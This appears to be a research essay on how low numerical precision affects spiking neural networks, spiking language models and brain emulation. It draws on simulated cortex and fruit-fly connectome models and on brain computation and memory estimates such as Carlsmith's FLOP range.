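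Gu and colleagues read these binary digits directly from the original 16-bit numbers, three digits per step, together with the sign and exponent. The result is in effect a shortened floating-point number of 13 bits. That the network keeps its accuracy is no surprise, since activations usually need only about 8 bits. (They also report almost no loss for image transformers, but the scores are identical to those from a test that seems to have converted only the keys and values in attention.)

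Extra neurons can also replace time steps. *Optimal ANN-SNN Conversion with Group Neurons* (2024) represents each unit by a group of spiking neurons and reaches 73.61% on ImageNet in two steps, compared with 74.35% for the original conventional network. Methods that use neither extra neurons nor richer spikes still lose much accuracy in short runs. *Reducing ANN-SNN Conversion Error via Residual Membrane Potential Alignment* (2026) reports 56.46% for VGG-16 at 16 steps, above Bu and colleagues' 51.0% but far below the original network.

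### Spiking language models

Language models show the same trade-off. *Training-Free ANN-to-SNN Conversion for High-Performance Spiking Transformer* (2025) converted a 346-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With 16 steps, its perplexity rose only from 22.34 to 22.69. In *Plug-and-Play Spiking Operators* (2026), a converted Llama 3 model with 8-bit activations averaged 78.85% on five tests with one step and 78.97% with two. A single on-off spike can't represent an 8-bit activation, so each message in this model must carry more than one bit.

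Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, criticize an earlier model, SpikeLLM, for using whole numbers as spikes, because this still requires multiplication. Their own method rounds each activation to a whole number, then spreads it over time as a series of on-off or signed spikes. A count from 0 to 15 takes 15 time steps with on-off spikes, while a count from −7 to 7 takes only 7 with signed spikes, but each signed spike has three possible values, or about 1.58 bits. They report that their models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, perform as well as the best conventional models with 4-bit numbers.

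Conversion can be exact if the original network already has low-bit activations. *Matterhorn* (2026) converted LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 4-bit weights and activations into spiking models that give bit-for-bit identical results. *NeuroFlex* (2026) likewise reports zero conversion error with integer arithmetic. In these cases, any loss relative to a 16-bit model comes from rounding, and the number of time steps depends on how many bits the activations need.

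Less exact conversions can change a model's output considerably. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) compared spiking versions of GPT-2 with their originals. The outputs agreed 88.3% of the time for the smallest model but only 71.8% for the largest. Errors may matter even more when a network acts on its surroundings, as a brain does all the time, because each action changes the next input. *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control* (2026) describes how conversion errors grow in such tasks.

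### Why brains can't rely on slow counts

Cortical neurons typically fire about 1 to 10 times per second, so a neuron sends at most about one spike on average in 100 milliseconds. People can recognize a picture within a few hundred milliseconds, which is too short for a single neuron to fire 15 times, let alone 255. If spikes come at random, estimating a neuron's rate to within 10% takes about 100 of them, or 20 seconds at 5 spikes per second. The brain therefore can't generally rely on slow spike counts from single neurons, though they might work for quantities that change slowly. Averaging over many neurons with independent noise would make the estimate faster.

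The timing of a spike can also carry information. If a neuron sends at most one spike in 100 milliseconds and its timing is precise to 1 millisecond, there are 100 possible times plus silence, or up to 6.7 bits. At a precision of 5 milliseconds, the maximum is 4.4 bits. It is unclear how much of this capacity brains use, but an emulation that transmits every spike as one bit may still have to reproduce the spike's timing accurately.

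*Matterhorn* uses a timing code of this kind. A timing code needs about as many time steps as a spike count, but far fewer spikes. Using silence to represent zero, the most common value, eliminated another 16 to 17% of the spikes with no loss in performance. Using silence for the values next to zero as well eliminated 42 to 44%, but raised perplexity by 0.36 in the smallest model and 0.24 in the largest.

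Engineers can also train a spiking network directly, using an artificial gradient as they do for binary weights. This avoids conversion errors, but the training takes a lot of computation.

Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, directly trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters that use a timing code. When a spike arrives, the receiving unit's potential starts to climb at a rate equal to the weight, so earlier spikes contribute more. In the next time window, the potential climbs at a fixed rate, and the unit's output is the time at which it reaches the threshold. The models did about as well as conventional ones on language understanding and common sense, but were clearly worse at predicting text. Their attention also uses some of the membrane potentials directly, so they don't communicate only by spikes.

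### What one-bit messages cost

A spiking network converted from a conventional one can match its performance with one-bit messages if the receiving units keep a finer running total and have enough time. The conventional network multiplies and adds once per connection, while the spiking network adds once per connection for every spike, or about 25 times if the average unit fires in a tenth of 255 steps.

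In practice, units can fire on only a small fraction of the time steps. Sengupta and colleagues found that a spiking version of VGG-16 performed 1.975 additions over 500 steps for every multiply-and-add in the original. For a second classifier, ResNet-34, the figure was 2.4 over 2,000 steps. If a multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, the spiking VGG-16 needed about as many FLOP as the original, and the spiking ResNet-34 needed 20% more.

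In chip simulations by Rueckauer and colleagues, a 32-bit addition used about a fourteenth as much energy as a multiply-and-add. But they note that moving data to and from memory takes around a hundred times as much energy as the arithmetic, and a spiking network may have to fetch the same weight again for every spike. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that spiking saves energy only if units average less than one spike per image. A code with at most one spike per unit can meet that condition, but the receiving units have to keep updating their potentials between spikes, and these counts of additions don't include those updates.

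## Does the tolerance of trained networks carry over to copying an existing brain?

This tolerance probably carries over in part. Simulated brain circuits work well with coarsely rounded synaptic weights, provided the rounding errors don't all push activity in the same direction. But the most encouraging simulation was tested only for whether its activity was typical of the circuit, and another individual's brain would pass that test too. Emulating a brain is also harder than rounding a language model, because the builders know neither the exact weights nor the exact output those weights should produce.

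Engineers using methods like GPTQ run the original network to choose how to round its weights, and they can run it again to check the result. Nobody can run a brain again after a destructive scan, so anyone copying one would have to rely on recordings made beforehand.

Rounding a language model also starts from exact weights, whereas a scan gives only estimates. Independent errors combine as

total error = √(measurement error² + rounding error²).

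If the scan misjudges the strength of a typical synapse by 30% and 4-bit rounding introduces an error of 8%, the combined error is 31%. Using more bits would hardly improve such an emulation. But the success of 4-bit networks wouldn't show that the emulation works, because its weights would be off by more than twice as much as theirs.

### A simulated patch of cortex

The most direct test of coarse weights in a brain circuit is *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution* (Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2021). It used a standard model of the circuit under one square millimetre of sensory cortex, with almost 80,000 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each neuron in the model adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and spikes at a threshold, and the synapses never change.

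The model draws its weights from three normal distributions. Most excitatory weights come from one with a mean of 87.8 picoamperes (a unit of current) and a standard deviation of 8.8. Inhibitory weights are four times as strong on average, and the weights in one excitatory pathway are twice as strong as those in the other excitatory pathways. Dasbach and colleagues replaced each weight with one of a few evenly spaced values and kept everything else at 64 bits.

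They then simulated 15 minutes of activity and compared three statistics with those of the original model: how fast neurons fired, how irregularly they fired, and how strongly pairs of neurons fired together. They counted a change from rounding as harmless if it was no larger than the differences between random versions of the original model.

Their naive method divides the range from five standard deviations below the mean to five above it into equal bins, and moves each weight to the centre of its bin. With two bins, the allowed excitatory values are 65.8 and 109.8, although most weights lie much closer to 87.8. The spread of the weights becomes 2.5 times too large. For a normal distribution, the method gives these spreads:

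| Allowed values per distribution | Spread of the weights (original = 1) | Effect when all neurons of a type have equally many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | firing rates too similar |
| 2 | 2.5 | firing rates too varied |
| 3 | 1.03 | close to the original |
| 4 | 1.31 | worse than with 3 values |
| 16 | 1.02 | within the baseline |

Three values work better than four because they happen to preserve the spread. Dasbach and colleagues therefore chose the range so that the mean and spread always stayed the same. With two values, this gives 79.0 and 96.6, one standard deviation either side of the mean. All three statistics then stayed near the baseline with 1 bit per synapse. The least-squares rule used for binary image classifiers would have put the two values only 0.8 standard deviations from the mean. This matches the individual weights more closely but shrinks their spread by 20%.

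In the original version of the cortical model, where the number of inputs varies from neuron to neuron, a single value per distribution was enough. Suppose neurons receive 1,000 inputs on average, all firing at the same rate. The number of inputs typically varies by √1,000 ≈ 32. Differences of 10% between weights add only 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2 inputs' worth of variation, which is negligible beside the 32. The firing statistics depend mainly on the mean and variance of a neuron's total input, so they hardly change when all the weights become equal.

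This is good evidence that typical cortical activity doesn't depend on precise weights, but it is weaker than "one value is enough" suggests, because the weights varied by only 10% to begin with. Replacing them all with the mean therefore caused a typical error of 10%, about as much as 4-bit rounding causes in a language model. Real synapses vary far more. Dasbach and colleagues cite a study by Teramae and Fukai (2014) indicating that simple networks with a few very strong synapses keep their firing statistics only if the weights have at least about 4 bits.

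The model's weights are also random, so it stores no memories that rounding could destroy. If someone replaced every weight in a person's cortex with the average for its type, the firing statistics might look normal even though everything stored in the strengths of synapses was lost. The baseline has the same limitation, because a rounded network passes if it differs from the original no more than another random network does. By that standard, a copy of a person's brain would pass if it differed from the original no more than another person's brain does. Dasbach and colleagues warn that, in general, neither task performance nor network dynamics predicts the other.

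Even comparing statistics requires long simulations. In 10-second simulations, the length several earlier studies used, the correlations in this model look no different from those of spikes shuffled randomly in time. A copy that had lost all coordination between neurons could therefore pass a test this short.

### A fly brain built from synapse counts

A model of the fruit fly's brain comes closer to testing function. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons using a connectome, a complete wiring diagram reconstructed from electron microscope images. They set the weight of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain, and made it positive or negative according to the predicted transmitter. That constant is the model's only free parameter, and the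 model uses no measurements of the strength of individual synapses.

The model still predicts a good deal of behaviour. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the model and in living flies, and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis (its feeding tube). The model predicted extension for 11 types and was right about 10. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 caused extension. The model therefore identified 10 of the 14 types that cause extension. This is more informative than its overall accuracy of 95%, because always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87%.

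In the same circuit, earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can trigger feeding. The two misses probably have more to do with biology the model leaves out than with numerical precision. One cell type probably acts by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which has no effect in a model where neurons are silent without input. The other seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model doesn't include.

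Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the weights at random while keeping their overall distribution. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a key feeding neuron fire in every simulation with the true weights, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. Real circuits therefore depend on which connections are strong, which the cortical model couldn't show because its weights were random. Shuffling is much more drastic than rounding, though, so we can't infer from this result how many bits the weights need.

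Predicting whether a neuron fires is also easier than predicting how much it fires. Shiu and colleagues consider the model's absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate. Such inaccuracy matters for a functional emulation because people differ in how readily they do things that all of them can do.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Evidence that brains tolerate random changes doesn't automatically apply to rounding, because rounding can be biased, and a small bias can do more harm than a much larger random error. Suppose 1,000 equal synapses push a neuron in the same direction. If each has an independent error of 10%, the total is off by 10% / √1,000, or about 0.3%. If each is 1% too weak, the total is 1% too low, however many synapses there are.

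Opposing inputs magnify the problem. If excitation adds up to 10 units and inhibition to 9, the net input is 1. Weakening all the excitatory synapses by 1% removes 0.1 units, which is 10% of the net input.

Plain rounding can easily create such a bias when weights are skewed. Rounding the 10,000 lognormal synapses in the earlier example to 16 evenly spaced values turns two thirds of them into zeros. Some of the others round up, but the total strength still falls by about 19%. Multiplying all the rounded weights by 1.24 would restore the total, and stochastic rounding would avoid the loss on average. Builders who know about an overall bias can therefore remove it, much as Dasbach and colleagues did by preserving the mean and spread.

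A simulation of the fly brain shows what happens when some bias remains. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran Shiu and colleagues' model on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which simulate spiking neurons directly. The model's synapse counts range from −2,405 to 1,897, but the 9-bit weights they used only cover −256 to 255. They clipped the 1,091 weights outside that range, or 0.007% of all connections.

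When the sugar-sensing neurons were active, most neurons fired at nearly the same rates as in the original simulation, but one group fired visibly faster. Wang and colleagues reproduced this shift on an ordinary computer by clipping the weights and changing nothing else. (A second difference, some rates that were too low, came from a simplified way of delivering the outside input.)

The model's equations suggest why clipping raised the rates. A spike resets both the neuron's voltage and its incoming current, so one spike arriving through an excitatory connection can cause at most one spike, however strong the connection is. By my calculation from those equations, about 160 synapses are enough to make a neuron at rest spike, so clipping an excitatory connection to 255 changes little.

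 Clipping an inhibitory connection from −2,405 to −256, on the other hand, removes almost 90% of its effect.

The test covers only a few hundred active neurons in one circuit, and the rates elsewhere in the plot stayed close to the original. But it shows that a tiny share of weights can matter if their errors are large and all push the weights toward zero. Spacing the values logarithmically would have avoided the problem, since 9 bits are then more than enough for this range.

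### Solving the neuron equations

An emulation with perfect weights can still go wrong, because the computer also updates every neuron's voltage thousands of times per second, and each update can introduce a rounding error. In *Stochastic rounding and reduced-precision fixed-point arithmetic for solving neural ordinary differential equations* (2019), Hopkins, Mikaitis and colleagues measured these errors on SpiNNaker, a computer built to simulate spiking networks. Its processors handle only whole numbers, so it represents voltages in a fixed-point format, which has evenly spaced values. The usual 32-bit version has 15 bits after the binary point.

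They gave a single model neuron a constant input, updated it every 0.1 milliseconds, and compared the time of its 650th spike with the time in a 64-bit simulation. The differences below are in milliseconds, for one of the four solution methods they tried. Negative numbers mean that the spike came too early.

| Arithmetic | Regular-spiking neuron | Fast-spiking neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 6.9 | −3.2 |
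| 32-bit fixed point, always rounding down | −172.7 | 18.7 |
| 32-bit fixed point, rounding to nearest | −2.1 | −40.1 |
| 32-bit fixed point, stochastic rounding | −1.2 | 2.3 |
| 16-bit fixed point, always rounding down | −22,786 | −2,391 |
| 16-bit fixed point, rounding to nearest | no spikes | 893 |
| 16-bit fixed point, stochastic rounding | 363 | 517 |

Across all four methods, the average error with 32-bit stochastic rounding was at most 4.4 milliseconds, while rounding to the nearest value gave errors of up to 68 milliseconds. Here too, random errors did less harm than systematic ones. At 16 bits, rounding to the nearest value turned an intermediate result into zero, so the regular-spiking neuron's voltage stopped changing.

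Whether 16 bits are enough depends on whether the emulation has to reproduce firing rates or exact spike times. The regular-spiking neuron took about 69 seconds to produce 650 spikes, so an error of 363 milliseconds changes its firing rate by only about 0.5%. The same error is far too large if spike times have to be right to within a few milliseconds.

The timing was surprisingly sensitive to small errors in the equations' constants. The compiler had truncated 0.04 to about 0.03998 instead of rounding it to the nearest available value, about 0.04001. Correcting this constant and another like it greatly reduced the timing errors, although both had been wrong by less than 0.1%. A wrong constant affects every update in the same way, so its errors add up. There are few constants shared by many neurons, so storing them in 32 bits takes almost no extra memory.

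Existing hardware reflects this division. SpiNNaker stores synaptic weights in 16 bits, and BrainScaleS, which uses analog circuits for its neurons, stores them in 6 bits. The simulation program NEST uses 64. Engineers choose narrow weights partly because memory on chips is scarce, so these widths don't prove that 6 or 16 bits are enough for a brain. Dasbach and colleagues also favour coarse weights with finer arithmetic, but note that nobody has established how fine the arithmetic has to be.

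### Feedback and chaos

Most image classifiers pass an input through a fixed series of layers, and language models feed back only the words they have written. In a brain, activity constantly returns to the neurons it came from, so the same wrong weight acts again and again. Suppose a group of neurons receives an outside input I and excites itself with strength f. Its activity x settles where

x = I + f × x, so x = I / (1 − f).

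With f = 0.90, the activity is 10 times the input. If rounding raises f to 0.95, a change of less than 6%, the activity doubles. At f = 1, it grows without limit.

Inhibitory feedback can have the opposite effect. If a pathway of strength g excites neurons that inhibit it with strength h, the activity for an input I is gI / (1 + gh). With g = 1 and h = 9, making the pathway 10% stronger raises the activity by only 0.9%. Brains contain both kinds of feedback, so recurrence may make them either more or less tolerant of rounding than a layered network. The cortical model is some evidence for tolerance, since it is recurrent and ran for 15 minutes without its statistics drifting.

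Its individual spikes did change, however, since networks of this kind are often chaotic. If a small difference doubles every T milliseconds, its size after t milliseconds is

initial difference × 2^(t/T).

Each extra bit halves the initial difference, which delays the divergence by only T, the time the difference takes to double. If T were 10 milliseconds, going from 8 bits to 32 would delay it by only 240 milliseconds. No practical bit-width could make an emulation follow the original spike by spike for a day.

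However, errors in the weights can matter even if chaos would make the emulation diverge from the original anyway. Two weather simulations with slightly different starting temperatures soon produce different storms but still have the same climate. If one of them has the wrong value for the strength of sunlight, their climates differ too. Rounding a neuron's voltage once is like changing the starting temperature, while rounding a synaptic weight permanently is like changing the sunlight. Rounding the weights might therefore change the emulation's habits as well as what it does at a given moment.

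### What the wiring diagram leaves open

A connectome doesn't directly show everything a simulation needs, such as how easily each neuron fires, how fast its voltage leaks, and how strongly a synapse of a given size acts. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the consequences with pairs of artificial networks. One, the "teacher", stands for the brain. The other, the "student", has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, and learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the connections often don't determine the activity, even in networks that perform a specific task.

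Uncertainty about the neurons' properties is a more basic problem than bit-width. If several sets of properties fit the same wiring, storing the connections in 64 bits instead of 4 doesn't help identify the right set. This uncertainty also weakens the comparison with quantized networks, where these properties are known and stay the same.

According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, theoretical work has shown that recording a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. These recordings would have to come from the brain being copied, before the scan. Datasets that combine wiring and activity already exist for animals, including one that covers nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in mouse visual cortex.

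Training on a task can also fill in missing values. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model from the connections of the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown properties until it could detect motion. The model's predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. This is encouraging for emulation, because training the model to do the task made it more like the real circuit. They also found that this approach is more likely to work when neurons connect sparsely, as they do in brains.

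However, all healthy flies detect motion. Task training can recover properties that a circuit needs to perform its task, but nothing in the training selects for properties that distinguish one fly from another.

### Noise and turnover in real synapses

The best argument for tolerance is that brains already work with imprecise synapses. Many spikes release no transmitter, synapses change size from day to day, and some disappear while new ones form. Yet people keep their skills and most of their personality for decades, so nothing important seems to depend on the exact strength of a synapse.

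Dasbach and colleagues add that nature uses discrete values, since synapses release transmitter in packets. But a synapse's average strength can still vary continuously, because it depends on the probability of release. A synapse that releases one packet 30% of the time is weaker than one that does so 35% of the time.

Turnover is better evidence than the noise in single spikes because its changes last, as rounding errors do. Suppose a synapse's strength drifts by 5% a day in a random direction. After 100 days it would be off by 5% × √100 = 50%, unless something pulled it back. People remember things for much longer than that, so either the memories don't depend on individual strengths, or the brain keeps repairing them. A single random error of 5% should be harmless in the first case, but in the second only if the emulation reproduces the repair process, which an emulation with fixed weights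 wouldn't do.

Turnover may also be less random than it looks. Neurons can adjust their synapses to keep their overall activity stable, so one synapse may weaken while others strengthen to compensate. If two synapses always add up to 1, each can drift between 0.3 and 0.7 without changing the total. Measuring only one of them would suggest that precision doesn't matter, but rounding both down by 10% would lower the total by 10%. Drift might also affect mainly weak or recent synapses and spare the ones that hold old memories, whereas rounding affects them all.

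Turnover therefore suggests that rounding errors should be safe if they have no overall bias and are no larger than the ordinary drift of the synapses they affect. For many synapses, 4 or 5 bits with well-spaced levels might meet these conditions. Researchers could test this by comparing how well two versions of a connectome-based model predict the behaviour of the animal it came from, one with rounded weights and one with random weight errors of the same average size.

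## How far should brain FLOP estimates be lowered for low precision?

Low precision justifies lowering an estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of about four at most, and many estimates by less or not at all. Uncertainty about the number of operations matters far more, since Carlsmith's range alone runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Low precision saves more memory than arithmetic, but the memory saving is limited because storing which neurons connect to which can take several times as much space as storing the connection strengths.

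### Where the 8 bits come from

Carlsmith's basic estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP per second assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each, and one FLOP per spike. Many earlier estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second, but Carlsmith prefers a much lower rate, mainly because of the energy that spiking uses. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

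He then asks how precise each operation has to be, and collects these figures:

| Source he cites | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Koch (1999) | 6 to 7 bits | resolution of variables such as the membrane voltage |
| Bartol and colleagues (2015) | at least 4.7 bits | distinguishable synapse sizes |
| Studies collected by Sandberg and Bostrom | 0.25 bits, about 1 bit, and 3 to 5 bits | information stored at a synapse |
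| Zador (2019) | "a few" bits | what it takes to specify graded strengths |
| Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) | as few as two values, or 1 bit | distinguishable strengths |
| Enoki and colleagues (2009) | more than two values | strengths that change in small increments |

He guesses from these figures that 8 bits would be adequate. That is more than any figure in the table, so the guess leaves some margin. But the figures measure different things, and none of them comes from rounding the values in a simulated circuit to see whether it still works.

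When a spike arrives, the emulation adds the synaptic weight to the membrane voltage, and an adder has to be as wide as the wider of its two inputs. A leaky voltage updated every 0.1 milliseconds may need about 14 bits with ordinary rounding. In that case, storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 saves memory but no arithmetic. Rounding doesn't save work on multiplication either, because an all-or-nothing spike requires none.

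### What fewer bits save

Rounding doesn't change how many operations a simulation performs, only what each one costs. NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation, has these peak speeds for multiplying tables of numbers:

| Format | Operations per second | Gain over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1 |
| FP8 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 2 |
| FP4 | 9 × 10^15 | 4 |

Even if the factor of 4 applied in full, it would only lower Carlsmith's range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to 2.5 × 10^12 to 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is a shift of 0.6 orders of magnitude in a range that spans four.

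The gain can look much larger when compared with 32-bit arithmetic. The B200 performs only about 0.08 × 10^15 ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so FP8 is more than 50 times as fast. Most of that speedup comes from the chip's specialized matrix units, which don't work with full 32-bit numbers, rather than from the narrower format itself.

A brain simulation might not get even the factor of 4. The matrix units reach their peak speed on matrices with few zeros, but a given synapse receives a spike only once every 1 to 10 seconds, so most inputs would be zero at any moment. Carlsmith's count assumes that silent synapses need no operations. A program that processed every synapse once per millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as one that skipped silent synapses. Hardware that skips zeros would therefore help far more than hardware that uses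 lower precision.

### Counting the same saving twice

Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second refers to 8-bit operations, but he says so only once, and a reader could easily take them for 32-bit operations. Such a reader might divide by 4 because networks run well in 8 bits, and get 2.5 × 10^14, but the original figure already assumes 8 bits. Only going below 8 bits can justify a further discount, and on the B200, going from 8 bits to 4 gives a factor of 2.

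The same mistake can happen on the hardware side. Performing 10^15 operations per second would use 44% of a B200's capacity at 16 bits and 11% at 4 bits. Someone who first lowers the estimate to 2.5 × 10^14 because 4 bits suffice, and then divides by the chip's 4-bit speed, gets 3% and so counts a fourfold gain as sixteenfold.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* summarizes Carlsmith's interview with the computer scientist. Pearlmutter called 100 full-precision FLOP per spike through a synapse "pretty pessimistic", because a synapse's state probably fits into far fewer bits and one full-precision operation is worth many 4-bit ones. He thought 1 to 100 lower-precision operations per spike was about right. This is a good reason to discount an estimate of 100 full-precision operations, but not to lower Carlsmith's high estimate, which also allows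 100 operations per spike but is based on 8-bit ones.

### Synapses, neurons and learning

Carlsmith's full range covers three parts of the brain's work, which differ in how much rounding they are likely to tolerate.

| Part | Low estimate (FLOP/s) | High estimate (FLOP/s) | What the high estimate allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission at synapses | 10^13 | 10^17 | 100 FLOP per spike |
| Neurons' decisions to fire | 10^13 | 10^17 | a detailed voltage model of every neuron |
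| Learning | below 10^13 | 10^17 | 100 FLOP per spike |

The FLOP estimate for synaptic transmission is the best candidate for lowering, but mainly at the low end, which counts only adding the synapse's weight. The high end covers an estimate by Sarpeshkar (2010), who counts at least 1 operation per spike for applying the weight, 40 for the rise and fall of the synapse's effect over 20 milliseconds, and 10 for learning. Even if coarse weights eliminated the first operation, 50 of the 51 would remain. The 40 operations trace a gradual change in small steps, and coarse rounding tends to fail on that kind of calculation.

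Some of the extra work at a synapse may not be arithmetic. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that one can simplify or omit Sarpeshkar's 40 operations. His best guess is still 10 to 100 FLOP per spike, because a synapse might adjust its effect to recent spikes, nearby chemicals and other conditions. He imagines it as a machine with dozens of states. Sixty-four states fit into 6 bits, so such a synapse would need little memory but many operations. Rounding couldn't simplify it further, because its states would be distinct conditions rather than values on a scale.

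Simulating the randomness of transmission takes less energy, and that energy does fall with fewer bits. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano, then at OpenAI, estimates that randomly drawing how many of ten packets are released, at 8 bits of precision, takes about as much energy as one FLOP. He expects that energy to grow in proportion to the number of bits.

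Firing decisions are a poor place to lower FLOP estimates for low precision. When Hopkins and colleagues tested Izhikevich's simple model neuron on SpiNNaker, ordinary 16-bit rounding stopped one type of neuron from firing at all. That model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^11 neurons. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, takes 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds, or about 10^17 FLOP per second for the same number of neurons.

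Rounding is more likely to erase small changes when time steps are shorter. Halving the step doubles the number of operations and halves the change at each one, so a simulation with ordinary rounding needs about one more bit to record the change. Carlsmith cites work in which networks of simple neurons synchronized correctly only with steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds. Steps that short require 1,000 times as many operations as 1-millisecond steps, and about 10 more bits for each operation.

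In Carlsmith's estimates, an emulation would need roughly as many neuron updates as synapse updates. There are far more synapses, but a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives, while a neuron needs updating at every time step. Pearlmutter expected firing decisions to add almost nothing to the total because synapses so outnumber neurons, which would be true if a program updated both equally often. Christiano suggests collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and computing all its spikes in that period at once, which would lower the number of operations, whatever their precision. The period couldn't be longer than a spike takes to travel, because a neuron's own output can come back to it as input.

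Pearlmutter's best guess is that learning doubles the total FLOP, as it roughly does in artificial networks. In those networks, the precision used for learning varies by step. NVIDIA ran most of the multiplications of training in 4 bits but stored the weights and the optimizer's variables in 32 bits, so the estimate could be lowered for computing the corrections but not for adding them up. If the brain's slow variables change rarely, their extra bits add little arithmetic and mostly take up memory.

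### Estimates scaled up from artificial networks

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to take a part whose job an artificial system can do, and scale up from the computation that job requires. Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He assumed that each of its million output cells requires ten edge or motion detections per second, and that each detection takes 100 calculations, for a total of 10^9 calculations per second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

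Newer estimates use neural networks that predict when the retina's output cells fire. Carlsmith calculates about 10^7 FLOP per second per cell for one such network and 10^8 for another, which he scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second for the whole brain. He gives these estimates less weight than estimates based on synapses.

Lowering the estimate for precision is legitimate in principle here, because one can run these networks at lower precision and measure the effect. Image classifiers usually tolerate 8 bits well, and brief retraining brought ResNet-50 at 4 bits to within 2.5 points of its full-precision accuracy. If the retina networks did as well, 4-bit arithmetic would reduce the range to the equivalent of 2.5 × 10^15 to 2.5 × 10^19 16-bit operations.

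There are two reasons to expect a smaller reduction for the retina networks. Both do most of their computing in the first layer, and coarse weights reduced the accuracy of Anderson and Berg's binary image classifier only in its first layer. One of the two networks also carries a state forward in time, so its errors can build up. The larger problem is scaling from the retina to the brain, which is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses.

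The highest estimate of this sort comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who needed a seven-layer network to reproduce a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. That network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for the whole brain. Dividing by four for low precision gives 5 × 10^20. The researchers think a smaller network could probably reproduce the neuron model too, and finding one might lower the estimate much more than low precision does.

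Estimates based on communication need no discount for low precision, since they already count bits. In Open Philanthropy's notes on Christiano, for example, a spike carries log2 1,000 ≈ 10 bits if a neuron fires about once per second and the timing matters to the millisecond. He estimates that neurons then send about 10^11 bytes per second over short distances, a tenth of what an older NVIDIA chip, the V100, can move to and from its memory. If brains and chips balance communication and computation in similar ways, the brain's computing power is at most comparable to the V100's 10^14 FLOP per second. That is a big assumption, but it doesn't involve the precision of synapses.

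### Wiring can outweigh weights

Storing the strengths of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at 4.7 bits each takes 59 to 590 terabytes, which looks like a nearly sevenfold reduction from 32 bits each.

But a computer also has to store where each synapse leads. In an artificial network, a weight's position in its table shows which two units it connects, so the wiring takes no extra space. That works because most of the table is full. A table for 86 billion neurons would have 7.4 × 10^21 entries, and even with 10^15 synapses, only about one entry in 7 million would be in use. A simulation therefore has to list each neuron's targets by number. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits (log2(86 billion) ≈ 36.3), about eight times as many as storing the synapse's strength.

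A program can shorten the list, because the order of the targets doesn't matter. For k targets among N neurons, the minimum is about

log2(N × 2.718 / k) bits per target.

Low precision can save more if a neuron's targets are close by. Christiano's figure for short-distance communication assumes that each neuron can reach about 10 million others.

| What the computer stores | Bits per synapse | 10^14 synapses (TB) | 10^15 synapses (TB) |
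|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 4.7 | 59 | 590 |
| Strength, unrounded | 32 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Target, anywhere in the brain | 37 | 460 | 4,600 |
| The same, ignoring order | 24 to 28 | 345 | 3,000 |
| Target among 10 million neighbours, ignoring order | 11 to 15 | 180 | 1,400 |

Even in the most compact version, the wiring takes more than twice as much space as the strengths. With full 37-bit numbers for the wiring, rounding the strengths from 32 bits to 4.7 shrinks the total from 69 bits per synapse to about 42, a factor of 1.7. An earlier estimate by Fiala (2007), which Carlsmith also mentions, gave the wiring an even larger share. It used 48 bits to identify the synapse, 36 for each of its two neurons and 8 for its state. Halving the bits used for the state would have reduced the 128-bit total by only 3%.

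Pearlmutter points out that spikes take longer to travel along longer fibres, which may also require extra storage. Recording a delay of up to 25 milliseconds to the nearest 0.1 millisecond takes 8 bits per synapse, again more than storing the synapse's strength.

Designers who only want to match a brain's abilities may not need to store its wiring. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step. This works for wiring that follows a rule. But a functional emulation has to store a particular person's connections, except where they follow patterns that can be used to generate them.

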